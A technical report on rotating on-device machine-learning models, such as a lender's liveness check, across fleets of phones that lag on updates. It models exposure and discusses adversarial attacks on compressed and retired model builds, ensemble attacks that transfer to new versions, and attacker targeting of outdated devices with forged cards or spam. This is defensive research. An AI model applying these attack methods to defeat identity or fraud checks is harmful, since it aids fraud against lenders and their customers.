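Rula and colleagues found that in every country, at least 10% of requests came from versions more than three months out of date. On Android, the share from versions more than 100 days behind was 17% in Germany, 24% in the United States, 36% in India, 40% in China and 63% in Nigeria. In some central African countries it was as high as 90%. Less-developed countries generally had more outdated software, but Egypt (22%) did better than Canada (32%). Countries differed less on iPhones, perhaps because Apple also updates older models.

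The researchers suspect that cheap phones with old versions of Android explain much of the gap, since some can't install current versions of apps. They also mention the cost of data. Most internet users in Africa connect through a mobile network, where a large update may cost money that it wouldn't over Wi-Fi. A lender whose customers mostly have cheap Android phones in Nigeria should expect far more devices to lag behind than one that serves iPhone owners in Germany.

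Manufacturers also update phones more often and more quickly in some countries than in others. Acar and colleagues compared countries in which Samsung phones had monthly support for about three years. In the five best-served countries, which included Luxembourg, Uzbekistan and India, phones received 37 to 39 updates with a delay of 18 to 21 days. In the five worst-served, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, they received 15 to 17 updates with a delay of about 50 days. Despite its prompt updates, India had a high share of outdated apps in the earlier study. The two studies cover different years and devices, but prompt updates from the manufacturer do not guarantee up-to-date apps.

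Price matters partly because a Samsung phone's support schedule often varies with its price, according to Acar and colleagues. None of the Samsung devices running Android Go, Google's reduced version of Android for low-end phones, had completed a period of monthly support, though there were only four. No Samsung tablet received monthly support either. But four US carrier versions of the Galaxy Z Fold3, a high-end folding phone, had also gone almost ten months without an update while Samsung still listed the model for monthly support.

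A model's age also makes a big difference to how many updates it gets. In the data that Jones and colleagues collected from US carriers, the number of updates fell sharply once a model had been on sale for about three years. When an older model did get an update, it arrived about as quickly as on a newer one. So older phones mostly miss updates rather than get them late, and an operator can't fix this by waiting.

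Rula and colleagues found that apps on the newest mobile operating systems were typically within 10 days of the latest version, and that apps were further behind on each older system. This correlation could have several causes. The app's developer may have dropped support for the old system, or the phone's owner may neglect all updates.

In January 2020, 11.2% of iOS requests came from devices that could not run iOS 13, the latest version, and another 12.8% came from devices that could run it but didn't have it. A reminder to update might help only the second group. On Android, a far larger share of requests came from devices that could not yet install the latest version.

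## Why can some devices never take the new model?

A phone that has been switched off since spring can still install the lender's new liveness model once its owner charges it and connects it to Wi-Fi. But a phone with an old chip and Android 11 may never be able to run that model. If it can't, its update lag *D* is infinite, and reminders and faster downloads won't help.

If *u* is the share of the fleet that can't run the new model, the share of devices still without it after *t* days is

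*S*(*t*) = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *S*ₑ(*t*),

where *S*ₑ is the same curve for eligible devices only. *S*ₑ can fall towards zero, but *S* can't fall below *u* until people replace their phones. An operator can estimate *u* from operating system statistics, which are evidence about software. The evidence below on builds, adapters and transfer concerns models directly.

### How many phones a version requirement excludes

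Google releases Android version shares at irregular intervals inside Android Studio, its software for app developers. The figures cover devices that contacted the Play Store within a seven-day period. They leave out phones without Google services, including many sold in China, according to International Business Times' *Android 17 Stuck on Just 1% of Phones Four Months After Launch* (2026). The table compares the December 2025 shares, from heise online's *New numbers on version distribution*, with Google's October 2026 release. The last column adds up the devices on older versions.

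| Android version | Share, 1 December 2025 | Share, 19 October 2026 | Devices lost in October 2026 if a model requires this version or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Not yet released | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 16 | 7.5% | 25.4% | 73.6% |
| 15 | 19.3% | 14.7% | 58.9% |
| 14 | 17.2% | 15.3% | 43.6% |
| 13 | 13.9% | 11.8% | 31.8% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
| 11 | 13.7% | 10.5% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
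| 9 | 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

Suppose the lender's new model requires Android 13 or later. In October 2026, versions 13 to 17 together had 1.0 + 25.4 + 14.7 + 15.3 + 11.8 = 68.2% of devices, so the model couldn't run on 31.8% of a typical Android fleet. In December 2025 the excluded share would have been 42.1%. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve in a little over two years. Some of the decline comes from sales of new phones, which a lender can't speed up.

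The 31.8% includes some phones that could install Android 13 but haven't, and Google's figures don't separate them from the rest. Android 13 came out in 2022, so most phones that were ever going to get it probably have it by now. By contrast, Samsung and other large manufacturers began distributing Android 17 widely only in the weeks before the October count, and International Business Times expects Samsung's budget models to follow in December and January. Many of the 99% without Android 17 will therefore still get it.

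If a third of phones could never take the new model and the rest updated as quickly as Chrome did in the earlier Android adoption curve, 66% of the fleet would still lack the model after 8 days, 49% after 81 days and 39% after 423 days. These figures slightly overstate the problem, because the Chrome curve probably already included some phones that couldn't update. But a lender whose customers mostly own cheap phones would have a larger share of them excluded than the Android average.

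### What stops a model from running

The simplest obstacle is a minimum system version. If the lender builds its new app release for Android 13 and later, the store doesn't offer it to a phone on Android 12, so the phone keeps its current app and model. Gemini Nano's system service, AICore, needs Android 14, so a developer who relies on it can't reach at least 43.6% of devices. The true share is larger because a recent version of Android doesn't guarantee suitable hardware. In *Check out what's new in Android 17* (2026), Google promises Android 17 to "eligible" devices but its Gemini Intelligence features only to "select advanced devices".

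A model can also need an operation that the phone's software lacks. A model file is essentially a list of mathematical operations with the weights they use, and a separate program, the runtime, carries them out. If the new model uses an operation that didn't exist when the developer built the runtime, the file won't load. A developer who packages the runtime with the app can update both together. But if the app downloads models from the developer's server, a phone with an old version of the app may receive a file its runtime can't read, and then fall back on its base model.

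Other phones have too little memory for the new model. Google Play's AI packs let developers send a large model only to phones with enough memory. In Google's example, one pack goes to a particular phone model, another goes to devices with at least 6 GB of memory, and all other devices get no AI model.

Models compiled for one neural chip, the part of a phone's processor that speeds up machine learning, run on the fewest devices. Compiling turns the model's general list of operations into instructions for that chip, which another manufacturer's chip can't execute. Google's documentation shows how to define a group of only devices with Qualcomm's SM8750 chip. A developer who compiles for that chip also needs a general version, which will usually run more slowly, for other phones.

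On Play, a device that matches none of the developer's groups receives the default version of the pack. If the developer hasn't supplied a default, the pack arrives empty. An operator that measures rotation by app version would count that device as up to date, even though it lacks the new model.

An operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the model's structure and replacing only its weights. Any device that ran the old model should then be able to run the new one, although a version compiled for a particular chip usually needs recompiling. Some devices may be unable to run the new model if the operator also redesigns it, for example by making it larger or dependent on newer hardware.

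### How one rotation becomes many builds

To keep older phones in the rotation, the operator has to make builds that fit them, usually by compressing the model. A build is a version of the model prepared for one group of devices. Quantisation compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, typically as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little to the result.

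*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) cites a Facebook estimate that its models ran on more than 2,000 different processors in tens of thousands of types of phone and tablet. The paper says an operator may need thousands of adapted builds for each full-size model. The estimate dates from 2019, and Facebook's range of devices is unusually wide. Almeida and colleagues found no such adaptation in ordinary apps.

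Each build needs its own tests, because a small change in average accuracy can hide changes on many more individual inputs. Hao and colleagues quantised three image classifiers to 8 bits. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 70.1%, but on 8.1% of the images, one version was right and the other wrong. For the other two classifiers, the figures were 6.3% and 7.9%. A lender that tested only the full-size liveness model could miss a group of customers whom the 8-bit build wrongly rejects.

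Rotation adds a security test, since each new build should resist attacks made for the old ones. With *v* builds per version and *k* retired versions, there are

*v* × *kv* = *kv*²

pairs of new and old builds to check. A lender with four builds and six retired versions would have 96 pairs for the liveness model alone. It could test fewer if attacks on one build reliably worked on the others, but operators typically validate only the full-size model, according to Hao and colleagues.

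That leaves room for an attack designed to fool only the build on the phone. Their method, DIVA, looks for a small alteration that maximises

*p*_full(*y*) − *c* × *p*_phone(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that each model gives to the correct answer and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. With access to both models, DIVA fooled the quantised model but not the full-size one on 92.3% to 97% of images. With only the quantised model, the researchers trained a full-size stand-in for the original and succeeded on 71.1% to 96.2%. If a shop sent the lender a doctored card image that had fooled its phone, the lender's engineers could run it through the full-size model and find nothing wrong.

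The cost of all these builds gives an operator a reason to stop supporting old phones, especially if few customers use them. Those phones then keep the last model that fitted them until the owner replaces the phone or the operator stops accepting its results.

### Apple's adapters

Apple offered developers a way to change what an on-device language model does without retraining the whole model. The developer trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a large model whose own weights stay fixed, and several apps can share the same system model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* puts the size of an adapter at about 160 MB and recommends hosting it on a server, so that each user downloads only the version compatible with their device. In principle, a developer could have replaced an adapter far more often than Apple replaced the system model.

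Each adapter worked with only one version of the system model, so developers who wanted to support several versions had to download a training toolkit and train a separate adapter for each. Apple suggested at least 5,000 training examples for a complex task and warned that adapters had "steep requirements to train (and re-train for OS updates)". Developers could reuse the examples for each new version but had to repeat the training and evaluation.

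Apple replaced the first test version of the toolkit with a second because the system model had changed. It then removed both and issued one full release, 26.0.0. In June 2026 a developer asked in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's forum, when a toolkit for the next system would appear. Apple replied that it was "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". The toolkit page now lists 26.0.0 as the last release and as incompatible with version 27 and later.

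A developer who had built a scam filter as an adapter could therefore keep rotating it on iPhones with version 26, but not on the most up-to-date phones, those with version 27. To cover both, the developer would have to maintain the adapter for version 26 and build something else for version 27, such as a prompt for the system model or a separate model packaged with the app. Even an operator that controls its own release schedule can rotate add-on weights only as long as the platform's owner supports them.

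### Is a mixed fleet harder to attack?

Fragmentation might make a fleet harder to attack, because if every phone runs an identical model, an attack that works on one works on all of them. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) examines whether a seller can quickly make many copies of a model that don't share the same weaknesses. Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, suggest compressing a model in different ways for different devices, so that no single attack defeats them all. An operator with a fragmented fleet already makes several builds, so it might get some of this protection without extra work.

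Whether a different model format protects against an attack depends on how well the attack transfers between builds. In tests by Hao and colleagues, a standard attack computed on the quantised models fooled them on more than 98% of images. On 30.2% to 50.9% of images, it fooled only the quantised model. Roughly half to two-thirds of the images also fooled the full-size model, although the attack wasn't designed to do so. The different format therefore gave some protection, but it would be a weak basis for a second check. A lender that rechecked each photo with the full-size version of the phone's model would still miss more than half of these attacks on average.

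Matachana and colleagues tested universal attacks, in which one fixed pattern fools a model on many images. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on two sets of small pictures, one of everyday objects and one of house numbers. They made pruned and quantised versions and tried the pattern from each version on the others. A pattern made for a pruned version harmed the full-size model as much as one made for the full-size model itself if they pruned after training, but only about half as much if they pruned during training.

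The results for quantisation were more misleading, because the quantised models looked sturdier than they were. On the everyday objects, attacks computed on the quantised models caused errors on 54% to 63% of images, while patterns from the full-size model and from the models pruned after training caused errors on at least 67%. Rounding had distorted the gradients that guide an attack (gradient masking), but the weaknesses remained. Patterns from the quantised models worked less well on the full-size and pruned ones. This offers some protection against an attacker who has only the phone's copy, but the attacker can use that copy to train a full-size stand-in, as Hao and colleagues did.

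The drop in transfer for the model pruned during training may have little to do with pruning. Pruning a finished model mostly preserves the features it has learned, whereas pruning throughout training leads to different ones. Research reviewed by Ding and colleagues found that attacks transfer more readily between models with similar features. Matachana and colleagues didn't train a second full-size model from a different random start, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference came from pruning rather than from training the model separately. Variety also reduced accuracy on one dataset, where the model pruned during training classified 79.5% of the everyday objects correctly, against 94.0% for the full-size model. On the house numbers, the loss was less than half a percentage point.

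Training a new model separately can make attacks transfer less often, even if the model's format stays the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested attacks that changed 10 bytes of a malicious file. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time when computed with full access to the target model, but only 35% of the time when computed on another model trained in the same way from a different random seed. The target was a malware classifier, so the figures may not carry over to photographs of identity cards. Still, they suggest that new weights in the same structure can give useful variety, which would suit an operator that wants every old phone to remain eligible.

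Other results on compression are mixed. *David and Goliath* (2024) found that quantisation can change the direction of the gradients in models for very small devices, which reduces transfer. The size of the effect depended on the dataset and the attack method. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that attacks that place a visible patch in the picture succeeded around 50% of the time, even against models with 2-bit weights. This is worrying for the lending app because an applicant could print a patch on a forged card more easily than reproduce a faint pattern across the whole image.

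Changing the input seems to help more than changing how the model stores its weights. *TREND* (2020) reduced each image to very few brightness levels before the model processed it, and found very low transfer between these models and ordinary ones. A liveness check probably wouldn't work with that much detail removed, since it may rely on fine texture to tell a face from a photograph of one.

The attacker can also respond to variety by extracting more builds. With *n* of them in hand, they can look for one alteration that makes all of the models as wrong as possible:

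maximise *L*(*f*₁(*x* + δ), *y*) + … + *L*(*fₙ*(*x* + δ), *y*), with the same limit ε on δ.

An input that fools several models is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. In the malware study, attackers who trained more models of their own succeeded almost as often as those who attacked the target directly. A fragmented fleet may make that training unnecessary, because the operator ships different models to phones that anyone can buy.

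Variety is most useful against an outsider who has extracted one build and doesn't know which one the target runs. Suppose half the shops use model A and half use model B, trained separately. Using the malware study's rates purely as an illustration, a forged card designed for A would fool A 90% of the time and B 35% of the time. It would then succeed in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 35% = 62.5% of shops, compared with 90% if they all used A. The benefit is smaller if the outsider also extracts B, or if the builds are only different formats of the same weights.

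The loan applicant owns the phone, so they know which build it runs and can tailor the attack to it. They can also buy a phone that runs the weakest build. An ordinary fragmented fleet makes this easier because much of its variety comes from old phones running models that the operator has retired. These models may differ enough from the current one to resist new attacks, but they remain vulnerable to the attacks that led the operator to replace them.

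## How much protection is left when only part of the fleet has rotated?

A lender that replaces its liveness model every month still has customers on old versions, and attackers eventually break each new version too. The remaining protection depends on the number of days between releases (*T*), the update lag (*D*) and the extraction time (*E*). No published study seems to combine these for on-device models, so the exposure formula below is this report's own calculation. The transfer figures come from experiments on models, and the comparisons come from software patching, where attackers also race against updates.

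### How long a phone runs a broken version

Suppose the lender releases a new version every *T* days, and a phone always installs each version *D* days after its release. The installed version's age rises from *D* days to *D* + *T* days, then drops back to *D* when the phone installs the next one. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey of research on how fresh data is when it arrives, describes the same sawtooth pattern for updates sent over a network.

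Attackers have a working attack on each version once it is *E* days old. The phone is exposed whenever its installed version is at least that old, which is the following fraction of the time:

exposed fraction = (*D* + *T* − *E*) / *T*,

where anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1.

If releases are monthly and attackers take 10 days to extract each model, a phone that updates 2 days late is exposed 73% of the time. The age of its model runs from 2 to 32 days, and the phone is exposed for the last 22 of those 30 days. A phone that updates 20 days late is always exposed, because attackers have extracted each version before the phone installs it.

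More frequent releases help the phone with a 2-day lag until *T* falls to *E* − *D*, which is 8 days. At that interval or any shorter one, the phone replaces every version before attackers break it. No release schedule helps the phone with a 20-day lag. However short *T* becomes, the exposed share of the fleet can't fall below the share of devices with *D* ≥ *E*.

### A fleet of prompt and slow phones

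Now suppose that 60% of the lender's phones update after 2 days, 25% update after 20 days and 15% never update. These numbers are invented, but they roughly resemble the measured Android lags. With *E* = 10 and monthly rotation, the average exposed share is

0.60 × 22/30 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 84%.

Exposure varies widely around that average. Each month, 40% of the phones are exposed for 8 days, and all phones are exposed for the other 22. An attacker who can wait for full exposure would do better than the average implies.

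With weekly rotation, phones that update promptly are never exposed, because their model is at most 9 days old. The exposed share therefore stays at 40% instead of swinging. Daily rotation also leaves 40% exposed, so the lender would do seven times as much work for no extra protection.

The result depends heavily on the extraction time, as the table shows for the same fleet.

| Extraction time (*E*) | Exposed with monthly rotation | Exposed with weekly rotation | Exposed with daily rotation |
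|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 days | 94% | 74% | 40% |
| 10 days | 84% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 days | 64% | 40% | 40% |
| 30 days | 36% | 15% | 15% |

If *E* is near zero, as it may be for an unencrypted model, rotation doesn't protect even the phones that update on release day, because attackers will break the new model almost immediately.

Nobody seems to have measured *E* across successive versions of a real model. The nearest equivalent in software is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the appearance of code that exploits it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Householder and colleagues of 75,807 catalogued flaws, of which 3,164 had public exploit code. The median time to publication of that code was 2 days and the mean was 91 days. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, argues that the median exploited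 flaw now leaves defenders no time. Its sources date exploits in different ways, and its median excludes flaws that attackers never exploited.

The comparison with models is loose, because someone who writes an exploit has to understand a new flaw each time, whereas someone who extracts a model can reuse last month's method. But the gap between the median and the mean matters for the formula too, because using the mean can understate exposure. Suppose attackers break half of the lender's versions in 2 days and the other half in 180. With weekly rotation, all phones are exposed while the easy versions are in use and 15% are exposed while the hard ones are, so the average is 57.5%. If the lender put the mean of 91 days into the formula, it would get 15%.

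### Phones that check at random

Real phones don't all have a fixed lag. The formula extends to any pattern of lags by using *S*(*t*), the share of devices still waiting after *t* days. A phone is safe only if it has installed at least the oldest version that attackers haven't yet broken. That version is somewhere between *E* − *T* and *E* days old, so

exposed share = the average of *S*(*t*) from *t* = *E* − *T* to *t* = *E*,

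with *S*(*t*) = 1 for negative *t*. As *T* shrinks, the average approaches *S*(*E*), so the operator can read the floor directly off its adoption curve.

Suppose every phone checks for a new model at random times, on average every 14 days, and installs whatever is newest. Then *S*(*t*) = exp(−*t*/14), and with *E* = 10 the floor is

exp(−10/14) ≈ 49%.

Monthly rotation leaves 90% of phones exposed on average, weekly rotation 64% and daily rotation 51%. Even very frequent releases leave about half exposed, not much more than the 40% in the earlier mixed-fleet example. In that example the same phones are always exposed, whereas here every phone is exposed about half the time, so a customer who was safe on Monday may not be safe two weeks later.

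Checking more often helps much more than releasing more often. If the phones checked every 7 days on average, the floor would be exp(−10/7), or 24%. If they checked daily, it would be practically zero.

Research on software updates often assumes random checking. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) reports that *Patch Me If You Can* (2017), a study of more than 400,000 Windows machines, modeled users' delays with a geometric distribution, the day-by-day version of this curve. But this assumption is too optimistic about the slowest devices. It roughly fits the first week of the Chrome curve for Android, but it predicts that only 0.3% of devices are still waiting after 81 days, compared with a quarter in the Chrome data.

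If the lender's customers updated like those Chrome users, even the fastest rotation could bring the exposed share down to 25% only if attackers needed at least 81 days per version, and to 10% only if they needed more than a year.

### Attacks that carry over to the new version

So far the calculation has counted every phone with an unbroken version as safe, which ignores transfer.

Ding and colleagues developed a method for training new versions of a model to resist attacks built on earlier ones, without collecting new training data or changing the architecture. They start with an ordinary model and its feature space, the numbers it computes from an image before classifying it. They choose a point in that space away from the real training images and alter computer-generated pictures until their features land near it. They label these pictures as the class they want to protect, add them to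 the real training data and train a new model from scratch. Each version gets a different point, so it learns different irrelevant features. In the lending app, the protected class would be "live person", the answer an attacker wants.

For each of three tasks, the researchers trained 50 candidate models and picked a sequence of eight. They chose each new version by attacking the remaining candidates using all the versions already released and taking the one that resisted best. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of everyday objects, it averaged 91.4%, compared with 92.1% for the original model.

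Their assumption of immediate replacement after a leak means *D* = 0 and *T* = *E* in the exposure formula, so the exposed fraction is zero and transfer is the only remaining risk. But even if the lender released a replacement the day attackers broke each version, a phone that updated 2 days late would still be exposed for 2 days in every 10. In the example fleet, 52% of phones would be exposed on average, which is worse than with weekly rotation.

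The mean transfer from one version to another was 19% on CIFAR-10, 13% on pictures of skin lesions and 2% on faces. These figures count only attack images that had already fooled the version they came from. If *x* is the exposed share and *r* the transfer rate, and attacks always work on versions the attacker has broken, the average success across the fleet is

*x* + (1 − *x*) × *r*.

With weekly rotation in the example fleet, *x* is 40%, so 19% transfer gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.19, or about 51%. The 2% transfer found for faces gives about 41%. At these rates, the phones that haven't updated account for most of the risk.

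That changes when the attacker uses every earlier version at once. Ding and colleagues built images to fool all the retired models together and tested them on the next model. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 and what each result would mean for the example fleet, assuming 40% of phones remain exposed throughout.

| Newest version | Weeks since version 1, with weekly rotation | Success on the newest version | Average success across the fleet |
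|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7% | 44% |
| 3 | 2 | 26% | 56% |
| 4 | 3 | 35% | 61% |
| 5 | 4 | 51% | 71% |
| 6 | 5 | 61% | 77% |
| 7 | 6 | 71% | 83% |
| 8 | 7 | 75.2% | 85% |

Frequent rotation therefore also helps the attacker, because every release is another model to learn from. The exposure formula leaves this out. A weekly schedule reaches the eighth version in seven weeks, and a monthly one in seven months. After seven months, a lender that rotates weekly would be on version 31. Ding and colleagues stopped at eight versions, so it is unknown how well their method would work with that many.

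With the combined attack, the attacker also doesn't need to know which version a phone runs. More than 90% of the images that Ding and colleagues made this way fooled every earlier version. A customer could use one card forged this way in any shop, although printing the image on a card would probably lower the success rate.

An input filter that tries to recognise and block images made from earlier versions cut attack success against the eighth version from 75.2% to 22.5%. In the example fleet, it would lower the average from 85% to 53.5%. But like any other screening model on a phone, the filter could arrive late, and an attacker could extract it.

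Less careful versioning gives much less protection. When the researchers chose the extra training pictures at random, 99.93% of the combined attacks succeeded against the eighth version when it had no filter. A lender that simply retrained its model every week might get little more protection on its up-to-date phones than on its outdated ones.

*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a similar concern about systems that choose at random between three to six known models, because an attacker may find one image that misleads them all. It proposes instead that each device generate its own set of models. That would avoid the update lag, but an attacker who owns the device could still extract the models.

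### How this compares with races to patch software

Lohn and Jackson (2022) give the closest published calculation in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*. They multiply the share of systems that haven't installed a patch by the chance that an exploit exists. They model patch adoption as an exponential curve that reaches half of systems in about 100 days, and they estimate the chance of an exploit from records of published exploits. The exploitable share of systems peaks at 41% after 55 days and falls to 8.5% after a year. These figures cover only flaws disclosed before a patch existed, which are about 22% of the total.

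Rotation has no equivalent to the decline after day 55. Installing a patch permanently protects a system from the flaw it removes, but a rotated model has the same kind of weakness as the one before, and attackers start work on it as soon as it comes out. Lohn and Jackson find that quicker installation of patches would greatly shorten the exposure even if exploits appeared instantly, but quicker installation of rotated models would be useless if extraction were instant.

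In both calculations, installation is the bottleneck. Lohn and Jackson conclude that installing patches faster helps more than writing them faster, just as checking more often did more for the lender's phones than releasing more often. If phones installed models as slowly as the systems in their study installed patches, even the fastest rotation would leave exp(−10/144), or 93%, exposed when *E* = 10.

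The abstract of *Patch Me If You Can* concludes that users' promptness matters less than how often researchers disclose flaws and how quickly vendors release patches. This appears to conflict with the result above, but the exposure formula allows for both. Under monthly rotation, cutting a phone's update lag from 2 days to zero would reduce its exposure only from 73% to 67%, because the phone would still keep each model long after attackers had broken it. Promptness matters more when releases are frequent.

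Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), tracked the patching of 1,593 flaws in ten Windows applications on 8.4 million computers. For the median flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit came out. At least 86% were therefore still unpatched, and *S*(*E*) is roughly the equivalent share for a model. The flaws date from 2008 to 2012, and several of the applications introduced automatic updates only during that period or afterwards, so a current app should be patched faster.

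Di Tizio and colleagues tested update policies against the records of more than 350 hacking campaigns by organised groups. A company that waited a month to install each update had 4.9 times the odds of being compromised compared with one that updated immediately, and a company that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. Even if a company updated immediately, 14% to 33% of the attacks aimed at it would have succeeded. Installing only the updates that fixed publicly known flaws, which were 12% of the total, would not have significantly changed a company's odds. This suggests that the number of releases is a poor measure of the lender's protection, since a release helps only if it stops an attack that would otherwise have worked.

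Models of internet worms give a sharper version of the same threshold. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* estimates that Code Red, a worm that could infect about 360,000 computers, needed about 7 hours to spread. A patching system that left most computers unpatched after those 7 hours would be practically useless. In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005), the outcome also depends on how fast the worm, the warnings and the patches travel. Like a forged card, an attack on a model usually doesn't copy itself, so it will tend to spread more slowly than a worm.

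### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that someone breaks every version *E* days after its release, even if that means repeating the work each week for a few fraudulent loans. If attackers got tired of repeating the work and gave up on half of the versions, phones that update promptly would be much safer than the formula predicts. Phones that never update would be no safer, because attackers need to break the version on those phones only once.

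On the other hand, a fixed *E* is probably too optimistic over a long series of releases, because attackers should break later versions faster. If *E* dropped from 10 days to 5, the exposed share under weekly rotation would rise from 40% to 74%.

The formula also treats a version as completely safe until day *E* and completely broken afterwards. In practice, one person may have the attack for months before selling it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models how attacks spread for flaws in server software, with the number of active attackers growing at random until the operator patches the flaw. If the formula treated attacks on on-device models similarly, a phone that is one day late to update would count as much less of a risk than one that is a year late.

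The calculation assumes that each phone holds a single version, but some phones also hold an old base model. Nappa and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that reached forgotten copies of old software on computers whose main copy was up to date. A phone with the newest liveness model could be exposed in the same way if an attacker can make the app fall back to its base model.

The share of phones still exposed is an attacker's chance of success against a phone picked at random. It is a much poorer guide to the chance of success for attackers who can choose their phone.

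## Do attackers aim at the devices that lag?

Suppose 1% of the lender's phones still run version 1 of the liveness model. An attack built on version 1 always works on those phones, and it fools the current version 2% of the time, the transfer rate Ding and colleagues found for faces. The attack succeeds about 3% of the time against a phone picked at random. An attacker who can pick one of the old phones succeeds every time, as if the lender had never replaced the model. Cutting the share of old phones to 0.1% would lower the average to 2.1%, but this attacker would still succeed every time if they could reach one old phone.

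The evidence that attackers take advantage of old versions comes from ordinary software, mostly browsers and phone operating systems, and not from models.

### How an outsider finds an old version

Rula and colleagues measured update lag using the line of text that apps send with each request, which can be quite detailed. Outlook on an iPhone sends its full version number, and Facebook's built-in browser sends the phone's model, iOS version and language. The researchers could extract this kind of information from about 87% of requests.

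The lender's server receives these lines, so the lender can see which phones lag. An outsider sees them only if the phone contacts a server the outsider controls, for instance when its owner opens a link. The line then describes the browser, not the lending app. That is enough if the target is a model that comes with the operating system, but it reveals little about a model that the lending app downloaded.

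Some attackers already check what kind of phone a visitor has before they attack it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit for breaking into iPhones through web pages. Code on the page works out the iPhone's model and iOS version, then loads the attack that fits. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, reports a similar check in attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites. The page identified the iPhone model from the way the browser drew an image, and the attackers' server replied with a zero if it had nothing for that phone.

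A model's answers can also reveal its version. An attacker with copies of versions 1 and 2 can look for an ordinary picture that version 1 accepts and version 2 rejects, then check whether the target phone accepts it.

The shop's customer with a forged card may have no way to tell and have to guess. If a share *x* of shops run the old version, a customer who visits *n* shops at random finds at least one of them with probability

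1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ.

With *x* = 5%, 14 visits give roughly an even chance and 45 give 90%. But every failure puts a forged card in front of a shop assistant. If staff catch the customer in a share *c* of failed attempts, and the new version always resists the attack, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)*c*).

That is 34% if *c* is 10%, and about 10% if *c* is 50%. A customer who knew which shops to visit would avoid nearly all of this risk, so even a version number on the app's screen would help them.

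A spammer doesn't need to know which filter version a phone has, because sending it a message costs almost nothing. If 5% of phones still had an old spam filter, a million text messages designed to pass it would reach 50,000 people. If each message costs *m* to send and each one that gets through earns an average of *v*, the campaign is profitable whenever *x*, the share of phones with the old filter, is larger than *m*/*v*. At a tenth of a cent per message and 5 cents per delivery, that threshold is 2% of phones. The share across the whole fleet is therefore a fair guide to this attacker's success, and each phone that updates reduces the spammer's income.

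Lecigne draws the same conclusion about booby-trapped websites. They remain useful for attacks on known flaws because they reach a whole population, some of whom will not have updated.

### When the owner keeps the old version

The loan applicant doesn't have to find an old phone, because they can keep or restore the old version on their own phone. The same goes for someone who wants to get a forged document past a card reader, keep a fraud score low or send an image that a content filter would block.

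The lender can see that a phone runs last year's release if each loan application includes the app's version number. This catches people who haven't thought to change the number. Someone who controls the phone can change it before the application is sent, so a current version number is very weak evidence that the application came from the current release.

A genuine app version can also mislead the lender, since an up-to-date app may have fallen back on its base model because the owner blocked the model download. The lender would learn of this only if the app reported which model file it had used, and an altered app could misreport that too.

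A lender can run the current model on the submitted photo on a server instead of trusting the phone's answer, but it then loses the savings and privacy of running the check on the phone. The operator of a content filter has nothing to examine if the filter's result never leaves the phone.

The lender could also compare each model version's share of applications with its share of confirmed fraud. If phones on version 1 send 1% of applications but account for 8% of confirmed identity fraud, somebody is probably using the old model on purpose. The comparison needs some care, because people with old versions tend to have older and cheaper phones and may differ from other customers in ways unrelated to the model. A fraudster's outdated phone is also harder to notice when many honest customers have outdated versions too, as with Chrome on Android, where they made up a fifth of traffic.

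### Attacks on flaws that already had a fix

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. An n-day is a flaw that is already public, usually with a fix available, so it should work only on devices that haven't installed the fix. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), a review of the flaws attackers used in 2022, concluded that n-days on Android worked as well as zero-days because fixes took so long to reach phones.

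One of its examples is a flaw in the software that runs Arm's Mali graphics chips. A researcher reported it to Android's security team in July 2022. The team decided it was specific to certain devices and passed it to Arm, which released a fix in October. Google found attackers using the flaw in November, but Android's security bulletin didn't include the fix until April 2023. Beer (2022), a researcher on Google's Project Zero team, described another group of Mali flaws that Arm had fixed but that remained open on phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo. He expected attackers to use the easiest route available.

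Owners who updated promptly were not always safe. In December 2022, Google found an attack on the newest version of Samsung's browser, which Samsung had built on a seven-month-old version of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. The attackers used two flaws that already had fixes elsewhere. Similarly, if an app developer ships an old release of a supplier's liveness model, customers can install every update the developer offers and still have a model that the supplier has replaced.

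Other attacks targeted phones that hadn't installed available fixes. The attacks on the Mongolian websites ran from November 2023 to July 2024. They worked on iPhones with iOS 16.6.1 or older, and later on Android phones with Chrome versions 121 to 123. The Chrome attack did not work on up-to-date phones or on those that were furthest behind.

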